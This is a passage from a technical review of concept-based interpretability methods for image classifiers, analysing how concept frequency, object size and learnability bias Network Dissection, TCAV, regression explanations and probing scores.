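In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same Places365 network with sparse regression, Network Dissection and TCAV, using each method once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. For the regression, they drew ten scene classes at random and compared the concepts with the largest coefficients. Four of the ten classes are below.

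| Class | From ADE20k | From Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The two lists share exactly one concept for eight of the ten classes and none for the other two (hockey arena and legislative chamber). Someone who saw only the Pascal explanation would conclude that the network recognises hockey arenas by toys and roads.

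Network Dissection had a similar problem. It found names for 123 neurons with both datasets, but many of the names differed. Neuron 239, for example, was a "pool table" neuron with ADE20k and a "horse" neuron with Pascal. The number of neurons with very different names is 60 in the main text but 69 in the appendix, which lists all 69. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Whether two names are "very different" is a matter of judgement, and the list includes two neurons that changed from "car" to "bus".

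For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues took 32 concepts with a base rate of at least 1 per cent and trained two vectors for each concept, one on each dataset. They compared the two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The 32 values in their supplement have a mean of about 0.087, which matches the average in their table, and a median of 0.078. Their text gives the average as 0.078, so it probably reports the median. The vectors were close to perpendicular, although each predicted its concept well on its own dataset.

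### Frequency, or something else about the images?

The arithmetic would predict the dog in the corn field and some of the other changes. The researchers list wall, floor, pole and dog as concepts with very different base rates that only one of the two explanations selected. But they replaced the whole dataset, so much more than frequency changed.

Base rates don't explain why chair was important for the legislative chamber with ADE20k but absent with Pascal. The concept's base rates in the two datasets are so close that p(1 − p) differs by a factor of only 1.2.

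The photographs also differ in what they show. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show whole rooms. Only Pascal's tree farm photographs have people in them. Differences like these change d as well as p, since a lamp can't help identify a bedroom if it is outside the frame.

The concept names also changed, which affects the neuron comparison. Pascal uses "bus", "airplane", "train", "potted plant" and "TV monitor", while ADE20k uses names such as "autobus", "plane", "railroad train", "plant" and "television". Those five Pascal names account for 27 of the 69 relabelled neurons. In all 27 cases, the supplement lists an IoU of 0.0 for the Pascal name on ADE20k, which suggests that ADE20k has no masks under that name.

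This weakens one of the researchers' checks. They concluded that the relabelled neurons do not respond to several concepts, because only 7 of the 69 passed the 0.04 threshold for both names on the same dataset. A neuron that responds to buses would fail that check if the buses in ADE20k are labelled "autobus".

The TCAV result is probably weak evidence about frequency. In logistic regression, if a concept becomes rarer but the images with and without it are otherwise unchanged, mostly the constant should shift, not the direction. The two chair vectors had a similarity of 0.034 despite similar base rates, so something else must explain the low similarity, perhaps how the chairs look or what surrounds them. The two vectors could also still give similar predictions, because correlated features allow different weights to do so. Applying the ADE20k vectors to Pascal images would show whether they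 do.

The two datasets would have differed even with a perfect vocabulary. The researchers retrained the network's last layer on each probe dataset to reproduce the network's original answers. The new layer matched 75.7 per cent of those answers on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal. The original last layer matches all of them by definition, so the shortfall shows how poorly the probe images determine what the network does, even when all its features are available.

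A cleaner test of frequency would use only Pascal, which has about 1,200 images with dogs. Keeping a random 45 of them would lower the base rate of dogs to ADE20k's 0.5 per cent without changing how dogs look or what the labels mean. If the corn-field explanation then no longer included dog, but still included it when the same number of random images were removed instead, frequency would be the cause.

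### When is the preference correct?

Whether frequent concepts should be selected more often depends on what the reader wants to know. They should be if the question is which concepts account for the network's answers across a given collection of photos. A single concept accounts for a part of the variation in Y proportional to p(1 − p)d², so at equal d a concept in 12 per cent of images accounts for 21 times as much as one in 0.5 per cent. But this result depends on the collection. Someone who plans to use the network on other photos needs the base rates of those photos, where the rate for dogs may not be close to that in either dataset.

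The preference for frequent concepts is an artefact if the goal is to find what the network responds to. Suppose a researcher doubles the probe dataset by adding ordinary photos without dogs. The network and the effect of a dog on its answer stay the same, but p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of photos that contain a dog, roughly halves, so the concept "dog" may drop out of the explanation.

The artefact most disadvantages concepts that distinguish one class from the rest. With 365 classes, the average class contains about 0.27 per cent of the images, and a concept found mainly in that class can't be much more common. A method may therefore select the more common concept "road" over "ice rink", even if an ice rink is nearly decisive for the class "hockey arena".

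A network can also come to rely on a concept because it was frequent in training. Choi and Lim (2025) found in *ConceptScope* that about 75 per cent of the images labelled "leatherback sea turtle" in ImageNet, a large photo collection used to train classifiers, show a beach, while 15 per cent are underwater. A network trained on these images may well use sand as evidence for turtles. An explanation that lists sand would then be right, but a probe dataset with mostly underwater turtles would hide the network's reliance on sand. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset distributed like the training data, but concede that this is hard because there are few labelled datasets.

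Sometimes a concept appears in too few images to estimate its effect. Leaving it out is sensible, but the explanation should list it as untested, because readers will otherwise take its absence to mean that the network ignores it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in a network's feature space and reconstructs each image's features from a few of them. It needs no concept labels, and researchers name the directions afterwards. Choi and Lim trained one on features from CLIP and tested it on six labelled datasets covering objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions. Its directions predicted the labels better than captions generated by two vision-language models did. The reported scores average over the classes in each dataset, so they don't show whether rare concepts get worse matches.

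The arithmetic for label regressions doesn't apply directly to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder penalizes how strongly each direction is active, so a direction for a rare concept adds almost no penalty on the many images where it is inactive. But the dictionary has a fixed size, and a direction used for a rare concept improves the reconstruction of only a few images. Rare concepts are therefore likely to be missing from small dictionaries and to appear as the dictionary grows. One could test this by plotting the quality of the match against each concept's base rate, using a score that does not itself rise with the base rate.

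## Does it matter how much of the image a concept fills?

A sofa and a light switch may appear in equally many photos, but the sofa covers far more of each one. In the UFO experiments, explanations built from labels tended to use large concepts as well as frequent ones, and the design could not separate the two tendencies. Size can affect selection because the method scores concepts by comparing areas, because larger things are easier to detect from the network's features, or because the network responds more to larger things. The tendency to select large concepts reveals how the network reaches its answers only in the last case.

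### The sizes that IoU can accept

Network Dissection has a score that depends directly on area. As described earlier, Zhou and colleagues compare each concept's mask with the region where a neuron's enlarged activation map exceeds the neuron's threshold. If M_k(x) is that region for neuron k in image x, and L_j(x) is the mask of concept j, the score is

IoU(k, j) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_j(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_j(x)|,

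where |·| counts pixels.

Let a be the share of pixels on which the neuron is active, and c the concept's pixel share. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

IoU ≤ min(a, c) / max(a, c).

The threshold keeps the top 0.5 per cent of activations, so a is about 0.005, though enlarging the map may shift it slightly. A concept's IoU can therefore exceed 0.04, the minimum for naming a neuron, only if the concept covers between 0.02 per cent (0.04 × 0.005) and 12.5 per cent (0.005 / 0.04) of the pixels. In the invented dataset of the first section, floors cover 20 per cent of the pixels, so their IoU can't exceed 0.025, and even a neuron active only on floors would not be named "floor".

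Even within this range, a score of 0.04 can mean very different things. If a share π of the neuron's active pixels lies on the concept, the IoU exceeds 0.04 when

π > (1 + c/a) / 26.

The table gives this minimum for several concept sizes, along with the share of the concept's own pixels that the neuron must cover.

| Pixel share of the concept | Highest possible IoU | Active pixels that must lie on the concept | Concept pixels the neuron must cover |
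|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 4.2% | 42.3% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4.0% |

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that Zhou and colleagues set the IoU threshold surprisingly low, at 0.04, without explaining why, and that even their best example neurons reach only about 0.30. The size limit partly explains these low scores, since a concept that covers more than 1.7 per cent of the pixels cannot reach 0.30, however well the neuron tracks it. But his objection is fair for concepts that cover about 0.5 per cent, where a neuron can be labelled with a concept even when 92 per cent of its active pixels lie outside it.

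Zhou and colleagues report that changing the IoU threshold changes the number of named neurons but not the ranking of networks by that number. The threshold doesn't affect which concept is chosen for a neuron, because that is always the top-scoring one.

Segmentation size matters even when two concepts have the same pixel share. Light switches and swimming pools both cover 0.2 per cent of the pixels in the invented dataset, so both could in theory reach an IoU of 0.4. But on a 7 × 7 activation map, one cell covers about 2 per cent of the image, four times the area of a light switch. A neuron that marked one cell-sized patch around every switch would have an IoU of at most 0.25. A pool fills about 20 cells, so the coarse map reduces its IoU only slightly. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, likewise notes that this IoU penalises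 errors on small objects more than on large ones and works less well when activation maps have low resolution.

### Which images enter the score

Network Dissection scores a concept only on images labelled for its category, so a and c must be measured on those images, although the neuron's threshold comes from the whole dataset. For example, if a neuron that responds to patterned surfaces were active on 2 per cent of the pixels in the texture images, acceptable pixel shares would run from 0.08 to 50 per cent.

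This also explains why labels that fill the whole image can pass. If Broden's 468 scenes were equally common, each would cover about 0.2 per cent of the pixels in the scene images, and on the same assumption each of the 47 textures would cover 2.1 per cent of the pixels in the texture images. But every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent of pixels and can't score above 0.055. A colour found on more than one pixel in eight can't be the label for any neuron that is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels.

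Pixel share is lowest for concepts that are both small and rare. A concept needs only ten images to be included in Broden, whose object labels come from ADE20k and Pascal. These two datasets together have about 29,800 images in the version described earlier. To reach a pixel share of 0.02 per cent, an object in ten of those images would have to fill 60 per cent of each, and an object in 50 would have to fill 12 per cent of each.

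### What a looser threshold changes

Keeping more than the top 0.5 per cent of activations raises a, which moves the whole range towards larger concepts. The table shows the highest possible IoU for concepts of four sizes.

| Activations kept | Pixel share 0.2% | 2% | 9% (average colour) | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| top 5% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| top 20% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
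| top 50% | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.40 |

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, tested Compositional Explanations on 100 neurons, with cut-offs from the top 0.5 to the top 50 per cent of activations. This method, by Mu and Andreas, extends Network Dissection by labelling a neuron with a logical formula, such as "black OR blue OR sky". As the cut-off loosened, the method selected colours more often and objects less often.

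The researchers doubt that area explains this, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average but moved in opposite directions. However, the areas they compared were probably segmentation sizes, which leave out how often a concept occurs. In Broden, the average colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object. The areas can hardly have been pixel shares. Eleven colours divide up all the pixels, while hundreds of objects share them, so the average object's pixel share must be far smaller.

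Their other observation is harder to explain by area. When they kept equal shares of the highest and lowest activations, the two ranges produced different mixes of labels. They conclude that neurons respond to different concepts at different activation levels, so looking only at activations above a single high cut-off would show only part of what a neuron does.

To study the other levels, La Rosa and colleagues sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five clusters and found the best formula of up to three concepts for each cluster. They used a ResNet18 trained on Places365 and probed it with ADE20k. They called a cluster "unspecialised" if its formula was one of a few that recurred across neurons. These formulas were usually unions of colours, or of colours and general concepts.

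| Cluster | Average IoU | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest activations) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest activations) | 0.09 | 0% |

The least informative labels have the highest scores. If a neuron's activity had nothing to do with a concept, the expected IoU would be about

ac / (a + c − ac),

which rises with both a and c. A broad cluster therefore scores well with any label that covers much of the image, and a union of three colours does. In the lowest cluster, 54 per cent of the active pixels lay on the label and 34 per cent of the label's pixels were active. Chance would produce the same figures if the label covered 54 per cent of all pixels and the cluster 34 per cent. The researchers also ran the procedure on untrained networks and got labels of this kind in every cluster.

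The uninformative range seems to be the one closest to zero, which is not always the lowest. In a DenseNet161 layer whose activations can be negative, the middle cluster was unspecialised 95 per cent of the time and the lowest only 5 per cent. A network may still use the uninformative range. Masking the lowest cluster in the ResNet18 changed 9.7 per cent of its predictions, compared with 11.6 to 13.8 per cent for the other clusters.

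### Why scenes win, and what other scores do

Most of the labels that Network Dissection returned in the ADE20k experiment were scenes. A scene's mask covers the whole image, so every active pixel in that image counts towards the overlap. Suppose billiard rooms make up 0.5 per cent of the images and pool tables fill 30 per cent of each. A neuron is active on all the tables (0.15 per cent of all pixels), on some of the surrounding floor (0.10 per cent) and in other images (0.25 per cent). Its IoU is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30 with "pool table" and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 with "billiard room", so it is labelled "billiard room" even though it covers every table and only half of the room.

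A scene name may still be the right label for a neuron. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the labels given to neurons in an AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scene names in the last convolutional layer received 86 per cent positive votes, compared with 75 per cent for objects and 39 per cent for textures. One layer earlier, scene names received only 29 per cent. The scene figures are rough, since they come from 21 and 14 neurons respectively, but they don't justify distrusting every label whose concept fills the image.

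La Rosa and colleagues describe two scores that split IoU into its parts. Detection Accuracy divides the intersection by the concept's area, and Activation Coverage divides it by the neuron's active area. The earlier reasoning also explains their limits.

| Score | Highest possible value | Value expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | min(a, c) / max(a, c) | ac / (a + c − ac) |
| Detection Accuracy | a/c, or 1 if c is smaller than a | a |
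| Activation Coverage | c/a, or 1 if c is larger than a | c |

Activation Coverage favours large concepts, since a concept that labelled every pixel would always score 1. Detection Accuracy favours small concepts, because any concept smaller than the active region can score 1, while large concepts have a low maximum score. Using either metric instead of IoU would replace one size preference with another.

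A variant called ImRoU, which La Rosa and colleagues credit to Harth, aims to reduce the number of scene labels. It subtracts from each image's intersection the overlap that a random placement of the active pixels would produce:

|M ∩ L| − r |M| |L| / n,

where n is the number of pixels in the image and r sets the strength of the penalty. If the concept is a scene, L fills the image, so the expression becomes (1 − r)|M|. At r = 1, every scene scores exactly zero, even for a neuron that is active in billiard rooms and nowhere else. The penalty considers only where in an image the neuron is active and ignores which images it responds to. It is a sensible correction if you want to know which object a neuron locates, but it can't tell you whether the neuron distinguishes scenes.

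### Size and what can be read from the features

Methods that learn a concept's direction do not have to keep exactly 0.5 per cent of the pixels active. Net2Vec originally applied this threshold to each filter before combining the filters, but Schwalbe found that omitting it made no noticeable difference.

Size can still distort the scores of such methods. Schwalbe points out that Net2Vec's original results for object parts, with average IoUs below 0.05, are no better than a detector that marks every pixel would achieve. Such a detector's IoU equals the share of pixels that the concept fills in the test images. In the invented dataset, it would score 0.20 for floors and 0.002 for light switches without having learned anything about either. A higher IoU for floors would therefore not show that the network represents them better.

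Large concepts may also really be easier to detect from a network's features, because a ResNet18 averages its last 7 × 7 map over all 49 positions before computing its outputs. If each position that shows a concept responds equally strongly, a pool that fills 20 positions changes the average 20 times as much as an object that fills one. A classifier trained on the averaged features should then detect the pool more easily. The network's own final layer receives the same average, so the pool may also have more influence on the network's output.

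### Does the network represent small and large objects differently?

Schwalbe tested whether networks encode the concepts leg, arm, foot, hand and eye differently depending on how large the person appears. She used photos from the MS COCO collection with the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16 and the object detector Mask R-CNN. She estimated each person's height in pixels from the annotated joints and compared three groups, which she called far (0.2 to 0.38 of a reference size), middle (0.38 to 0.71) and close (0.71 to 1.33).

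For each body part, Schwalbe trained one linear detector on all sizes and tested it on each size group. The results differed between groups no more than she expected, given that IoU penalises small objects. For the two classifiers, she also trained detectors on one group at a time, which sometimes gave worse results even on that same group. In the best-performing layers, the directions learned from single groups had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction learned from all sizes, and the direction from the far group deviated most. She concludes that the representation is "mostly size invariant".

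That seems right for these concepts, but size could still have some effect. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and no combination of the single-size directions had a similarity above 0.95 to the overall direction. She also left out very small people, whose body parts would have been the hardest test.

More importantly, the detectors work on one position of the activation map at a time. A network can represent hands of every size in the same direction and still give a large hand more influence, because the large hand activates more positions before the averaging step. Shared directions show that the network can recognise small and large instances in a similar way, but not that its answer depends equally on both. To test whether it does, a researcher could paste the same object at several sizes onto one background and record how the network's answer changes.

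### The part of the image the concept doesn't fill

The smaller a concept is, the more of the image is background. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested how much concept vectors depend on the background. They used seven networks, including convolutional networks and transformers (which process an image as a set of patches), with 20 concepts from Pascal VOC and 50 from a subset of ImageNet. They trained linear detectors on ordinary photos, then cut out the objects in the test photos and pasted them onto ten types of background.

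The changes were often large. For the Net2Vec detectors, the IoU for aeroplanes was 11.3 per cent higher on fields than on arbitrary backgrounds, but 19.9 per cent lower indoors and 26.9 per cent lower in front of machinery. For cats it was 8.4 per cent higher indoors. Nearly every concept scored lower in front of machinery, and the researchers think its rich texture may be the cause. If so, that drop is due more to visual clutter than to a learned association between objects and their usual surroundings.

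Road backgrounds changed detection of horses, cows, sheep, red foxes, wild boars and elephants by less than 3 per cent with both detector types tested by Schwalbe and colleagues. This gives little support to their warning that the detectors find wild animals less well on roads. With Net2Vec, detection fell by 10.9 per cent for boats and 9.7 per cent for street signs.

Training the vectors on photos with randomised backgrounds raised the IoU on randomised test images, with little or no loss on the original ones. One replacement background per training photo was enough. At least part of the bias therefore came from the photos that defined the concept, not from the network. The new vectors also pointed in clearly different directions from the old ones, so the background can change how a method represents a concept.

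The researchers did not vary object size, so the study doesn't show that small concepts are affected more. It also measures how well a concept can be located from the features, not whether the network's answer depends on that concept.

### When labels cover only whole images

Many concept labels, such as the bird attributes in CUB and the example pictures for TCAV, have no masks and record only that a concept is present. Methods that use these labels score whole images, so the limits on IoU do not apply, and a small part such as an eye counts as much as a larger one such as a wing. By contrast, Network Dissection treats the scene and texture labels in Broden as masks that fill the image.

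A concept's size can still affect which features a classifier learns to use. If a classifier is trained to recognise light switches from whole photos, 99.5 per cent of each positive example is something else, and it may learn to recognise indoor walls instead. Without masks, a researcher can't cut out the switch and change its surroundings, as Schwalbe and colleagues did with their objects.

A regression on the labels, such as the bedroom formula, uses neither features nor masks, so a concept's size can affect the result only by changing the network's answers. Suppose a bed raises the rate of "bedroom" answers by 60 percentage points when it fills much of the photo and by 10 points when it is a small shape in the corner. If both cases are equally common, the average difference is 35 points, and the regression's weight on "bed" doesn't show that the network responds mostly to large beds.

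## Can the network detect the concepts that are used to explain it?

A concept's labels can predict a network's answers even if the network can't detect the concept. To check whether it can, researchers measure the concept's learnability. They freeze the network, record its features for every labelled image, train a linear classifier to predict the concept label from those features, and score the classifier on images that weren't used to train it.

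### A fair score for rare and common concepts

The obvious score is precision, the share of the classifier's detections that are correct, but it depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a classifier finds 60 per cent of the photos with a dog and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the photos without one. At Pascal's base rate of 12 per cent, its precision is

0.60 × 0.12 / (0.60 × 0.12 + 0.01 × 0.88) = 89 per cent.

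If only one photo in 365 showed a dog, the same classifier would have a precision of 14 per cent, because many more photos without dogs could cause false alarms.

Average precision has the same problem. To compute it, you rank the images by the classifier's score, take the precision at the position of each positive image, and average the results. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of how to trace generated images to their source, notes that a classifier with no skill has an average precision equal to the base rate.

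Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai (2012), in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, proposed a correction that replaces the actual number of positives with a constant. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, adapted it to the classification of whole images:

normalised precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

TPR is the share of positive images that the classifier finds, FPR is the share of negative images that it wrongly labels as positive, and π is a base rate that the researcher sets once for all concepts. Averaging the precision computed from these three values over different levels of TPR gives the normalised average precision.

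Normalising average precision for the number of examples in each category can reverse a ranking. One detector that Hoiem and colleagues tested had a plain average precision of 41.0 per cent for people and 21.4 per cent for cows, but the test images contained 4,528 people and only 244 cows. After normalisation, people scored 21.4 per cent and cows 31.1 per cent.

### Concepts against classes

In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues used this score to compare concepts with the target classes they explain. They trained a classifier for each concept on features from the last layer before the outputs of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For the classes, they used the scores of the networks they were explaining. They set π to 1/365 for Broden and Places365 and to 1/200 for CUB, so a classifier with no skill would score 0.27 per cent on the first two and 0.5 per cent on CUB.

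| | Median normalised average precision | Approximate area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts | 7.6% | 90% |
| Places365 classes | 37.5% | 97% |
| CUB concepts | 2.3% | 77% |
| CUB classes | 65.9% | 99% |

The last column is a conversion, not a result from the paper. It assumes the classifier's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for images with the concept and one for images without it.

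Concepts are harder to detect than classes on either scale, but the typical Broden concept is still detectable, though not reliably. Its score of 7.6 per cent looks low partly because π is 1/365. At that value, a classifier that finds 60 per cent of the positives and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the negatives has a normalised precision of 7.6 per cent. The bird attributes are much closer to chance.

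Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether explanations pick out the few concepts that are easy to learn. They drew ten scene classes at random and looked at the five concepts with the highest coefficients in each class's Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Of these 50 concepts, 36 were harder to learn than the class they explained, and every class had at least one such concept. Five of the ten classes are below, with normalised average precision in per cent.

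| Class | Concepts easier than the class | Concepts harder than the class |
|---|---|---|
| bathroom (43.3) | none | toilet 39.9, shower 18.8, countertop 12.6, bathtub 11.1, screen door 9.6 |
| kitchen (33.9) | none | work surface 24.8, stove 18.2, cabinet 10.3, refrigerator 8.8, doorframe 2.8 |
| art gallery (27.4) | binder 42.6 | drawing 10.8, painting 10.5, frame 2.5, sculpture 0.7 |
| indoor store (20.4) | shanties 72.5 | patty 18.5, bookcase 13.5, shelf 4.2, cup 1.3 |
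| performance arena (38.8) | tennis court 74.0, grandstand 44.4, ice rink 40.7 | valley 19.0, stage 11.9 |

The bathroom explanation suggests that the network finds a toilet, a shower and a bathtub and concludes that the room is a bathroom. But bathtubs score 11.1 per cent and bathrooms 43.3, so the network can hardly be recognising most bathrooms by first finding the bathtub. It may instead respond to tiles, colours or the layout of the room, with bathtubs in the explanation only because they occur in the same photos. Toilets are less clear, because they score only 3.4 points below bathrooms and the paper gives no margins of error.

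### Does a concept have to be easier than the class?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network first learns to detect beds and then uses them to recognise bedrooms. If beds are harder to learn than bedrooms, they say, the network can't be doing this. They therefore treat learnability as necessary and recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the target class.

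This conflates being able to detect a concept with being able to detect it more easily than the class. A network clearly needs the first, in some form, to use a concept. It doesn't need the second, because it can combine several unreliable signs into a reliable answer. Suppose three objects appear in every bathroom and nowhere else, each with a learnability of 7.6 per cent, and the three detectors make independent errors. On the bell-curve assumption, adding their scores would detect bathrooms with a normalised average precision of about 54 per cent. Real objects are less dependable signs and their detectors' errors overlap, so the network would need more of them, but the class can still be easier to detect than any of them.

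The recommendation would also give strange results for the classes in the table. The bathroom and kitchen explanations would lose all five concepts. The art gallery explanation would keep "binder" but lose drawings, paintings, frames and sculptures, and the indoor store explanation would keep only "shanties". A fixed minimum, such as a score well above chance on enough test images, would be easier to defend, but it is not at all obvious what the minimum should be.

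### Reasons for a low score

The features came from an ImageNet network, while the explanations were of a network trained on scenes. Ramaswamy and colleagues repeated the measurement with features from a Places365 network and report no significant difference. They give no figures, but the mismatch probably doesn't matter much for the Broden results.

The problem is more serious for the bird attributes, because the class score of 65.9 per cent comes from a network trained on birds, while the concept score of 2.3 per cent comes from ImageNet features. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues learned to predict the attributes with few errors, so the 2.3 per cent is probably a poor guide to what those models can detect. Networks trained directly on visual attributes can score very high. *Attention IoU* (2025) reports normalised average precisions of 99.8 per cent for eyeglasses and 99.4 per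 cent for "male" in celebrity photos, although these were the two best of 40 attributes.

Normalisation corrects the score for a concept's rarity, but the classifier for a rare concept still has few positives to train on. The researchers allowed concepts with as few as eleven positives. If they split the images as in their other experiments, with 60 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing, such a concept would have six or seven positives for training and about two for testing. The classifier would have to learn 512 weights from those six or seven, whereas Places365 has thousands of training photos per class. A fairer comparison would train a linear classifier for "bathroom" on as few positives as the one for "bathtub" and use the same features for both.

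Missing labels can lower the score even more. Suppose a classifier detects cups perfectly, but the annotators overlooked a cup in 1 per cent of the photos they marked as having none. The classifier's correct detections in those photos would count as false alarms, and its normalised average precision would be 22 per cent. Missing labels may partly explain the low score for cups in the table (1.3 per cent), since cups are small and easy to overlook.

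The network may also use a cruder version of the concept. If it responds to white, curved, shiny surfaces, it will react to sinks and bathtubs as well as toilets, so "toilet" will get a mediocre score. An explanation that names the toilet would then identify some of the evidence the network uses but name the wrong concept. A network could also use a concept in an earlier layer and not carry it through to the last layer before the outputs. The classifiers examined only that last layer, so they could miss such a concept.

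### Reasons for a high score

A classifier can also do well for reasons that have little to do with how the network represents the concept. Most work on this problem concerns language models, where researchers call such a classifier a probe. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the features encode a property or only that the probe has learned the task.

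Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. They trained classifiers to use these numbers to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a classifier could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

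| Classifier | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three classifiers are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with the large hidden layer can memorise nearly anything. This supports the choice of linear classifiers in the learnability study. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because the linear classifier still reached 96.3 per cent when Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's trained layers with untrained ones.

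Later work disputed what the control task measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is a poor stand-in for a language task because the best model for it is a pure memoriser. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that features can't contain the information needed for a random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how compactly the labels can be encoded using the features, a score that also counts the effort the probe needs.

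Researchers still use control tasks with larger models, and design them to test for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which of the model's internal states will work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in area under the ROC curve for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen.

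The same control would work for image concepts, using the kind of scene instead of the position. A classifier for toilets might only be recognising bathrooms. To check, a researcher could shuffle the toilet labels within each kind of scene, so that bathroom photos swap labels only with other bathroom photos, and then train a second classifier on the shuffled labels. If both classifiers do equally well, the first has learned nothing about toilets except which scenes they appear in. Shanties and tennis courts, which score above 70 per cent, are good candidates for this test because each probably appears in only one or two kinds of scene.

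Control tasks can't show whether the network uses what the classifier, or probe, finds. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which components of a model contribute to a probe's score and which to the model's output. In three of four settings, removing the components that mattered only to the probe never changed the output, and in the fourth it did so in 25 per cent of cases. Removing the components that mattered only to the output changed the output every time and hardly affected the probe. The probe had found real information about the concept, but much of it came from parts of the model that had little influence on the answer.

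### Simple properties take up more room

With natural photos, it is hard to tell whether a low score is due to the network, the labels or the classifier, because nobody knows exactly what the network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) avoided this problem by training networks to output several independent properties of artificial data.

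In the simplest experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. It had to report an easy property, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. It learned to report both perfectly on new data, but the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the outputs, and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

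The hard property mattered just as much to the network's answers as the easy one. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the features along the hard property's direction, they could flip the network's answer about that property without affecting its answer about the easy one. Flipping the answer about the easy property took a larger shift. A method that ranks properties by variance would therefore underrate a property that the network fully relies on.

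The network's last step is a linear classifier that separates both properties perfectly, so learnability doesn't depend directly on variance. But variance can matter when there are few examples. A yes-or-no property accounts for a variance of p(1 − p)‖Δ‖², where p is its base rate and Δ is the difference between the average features with and without it. Both properties had a base rate of 50 per cent, so a tenfold difference in variance means that Δ is about 3.2 times shorter for the hard property. A linear classifier then needs weights about 3.2 times larger to separate the two cases by the same margin. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained their classifiers with a penalty on the squared weights, which would be ten times as high for the hard property. A concept that the network computes perfectly could therefore look hard to learn if it accounts for little of the variance and has few positive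 images.

Part of the imbalance arises because networks usually learn simple properties first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the complex property first, the gap narrowed. The rest seems to arise because a network can compute a complex property in many ways. It can break down "the sum is odd" into different intermediate steps, so some of the relevant variance belongs to those steps rather than to the final result. When the researchers included the variance from these steps and also trained the complex property first, the gap disappeared.

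Frequency had an effect too. Properties present in 10 per cent of the training data accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent, although the network's output was perfectly accurate for both. Some of this difference is arithmetic, since p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the rare property and 0.25 for the common one, so with the same Δ the rare property would account for only 36 per cent as much variance. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the effect to the network's learning common properties earlier, but they present the result only as a plot, so it is difficult to tell how much of the effect remains after correcting for p(1 − p).

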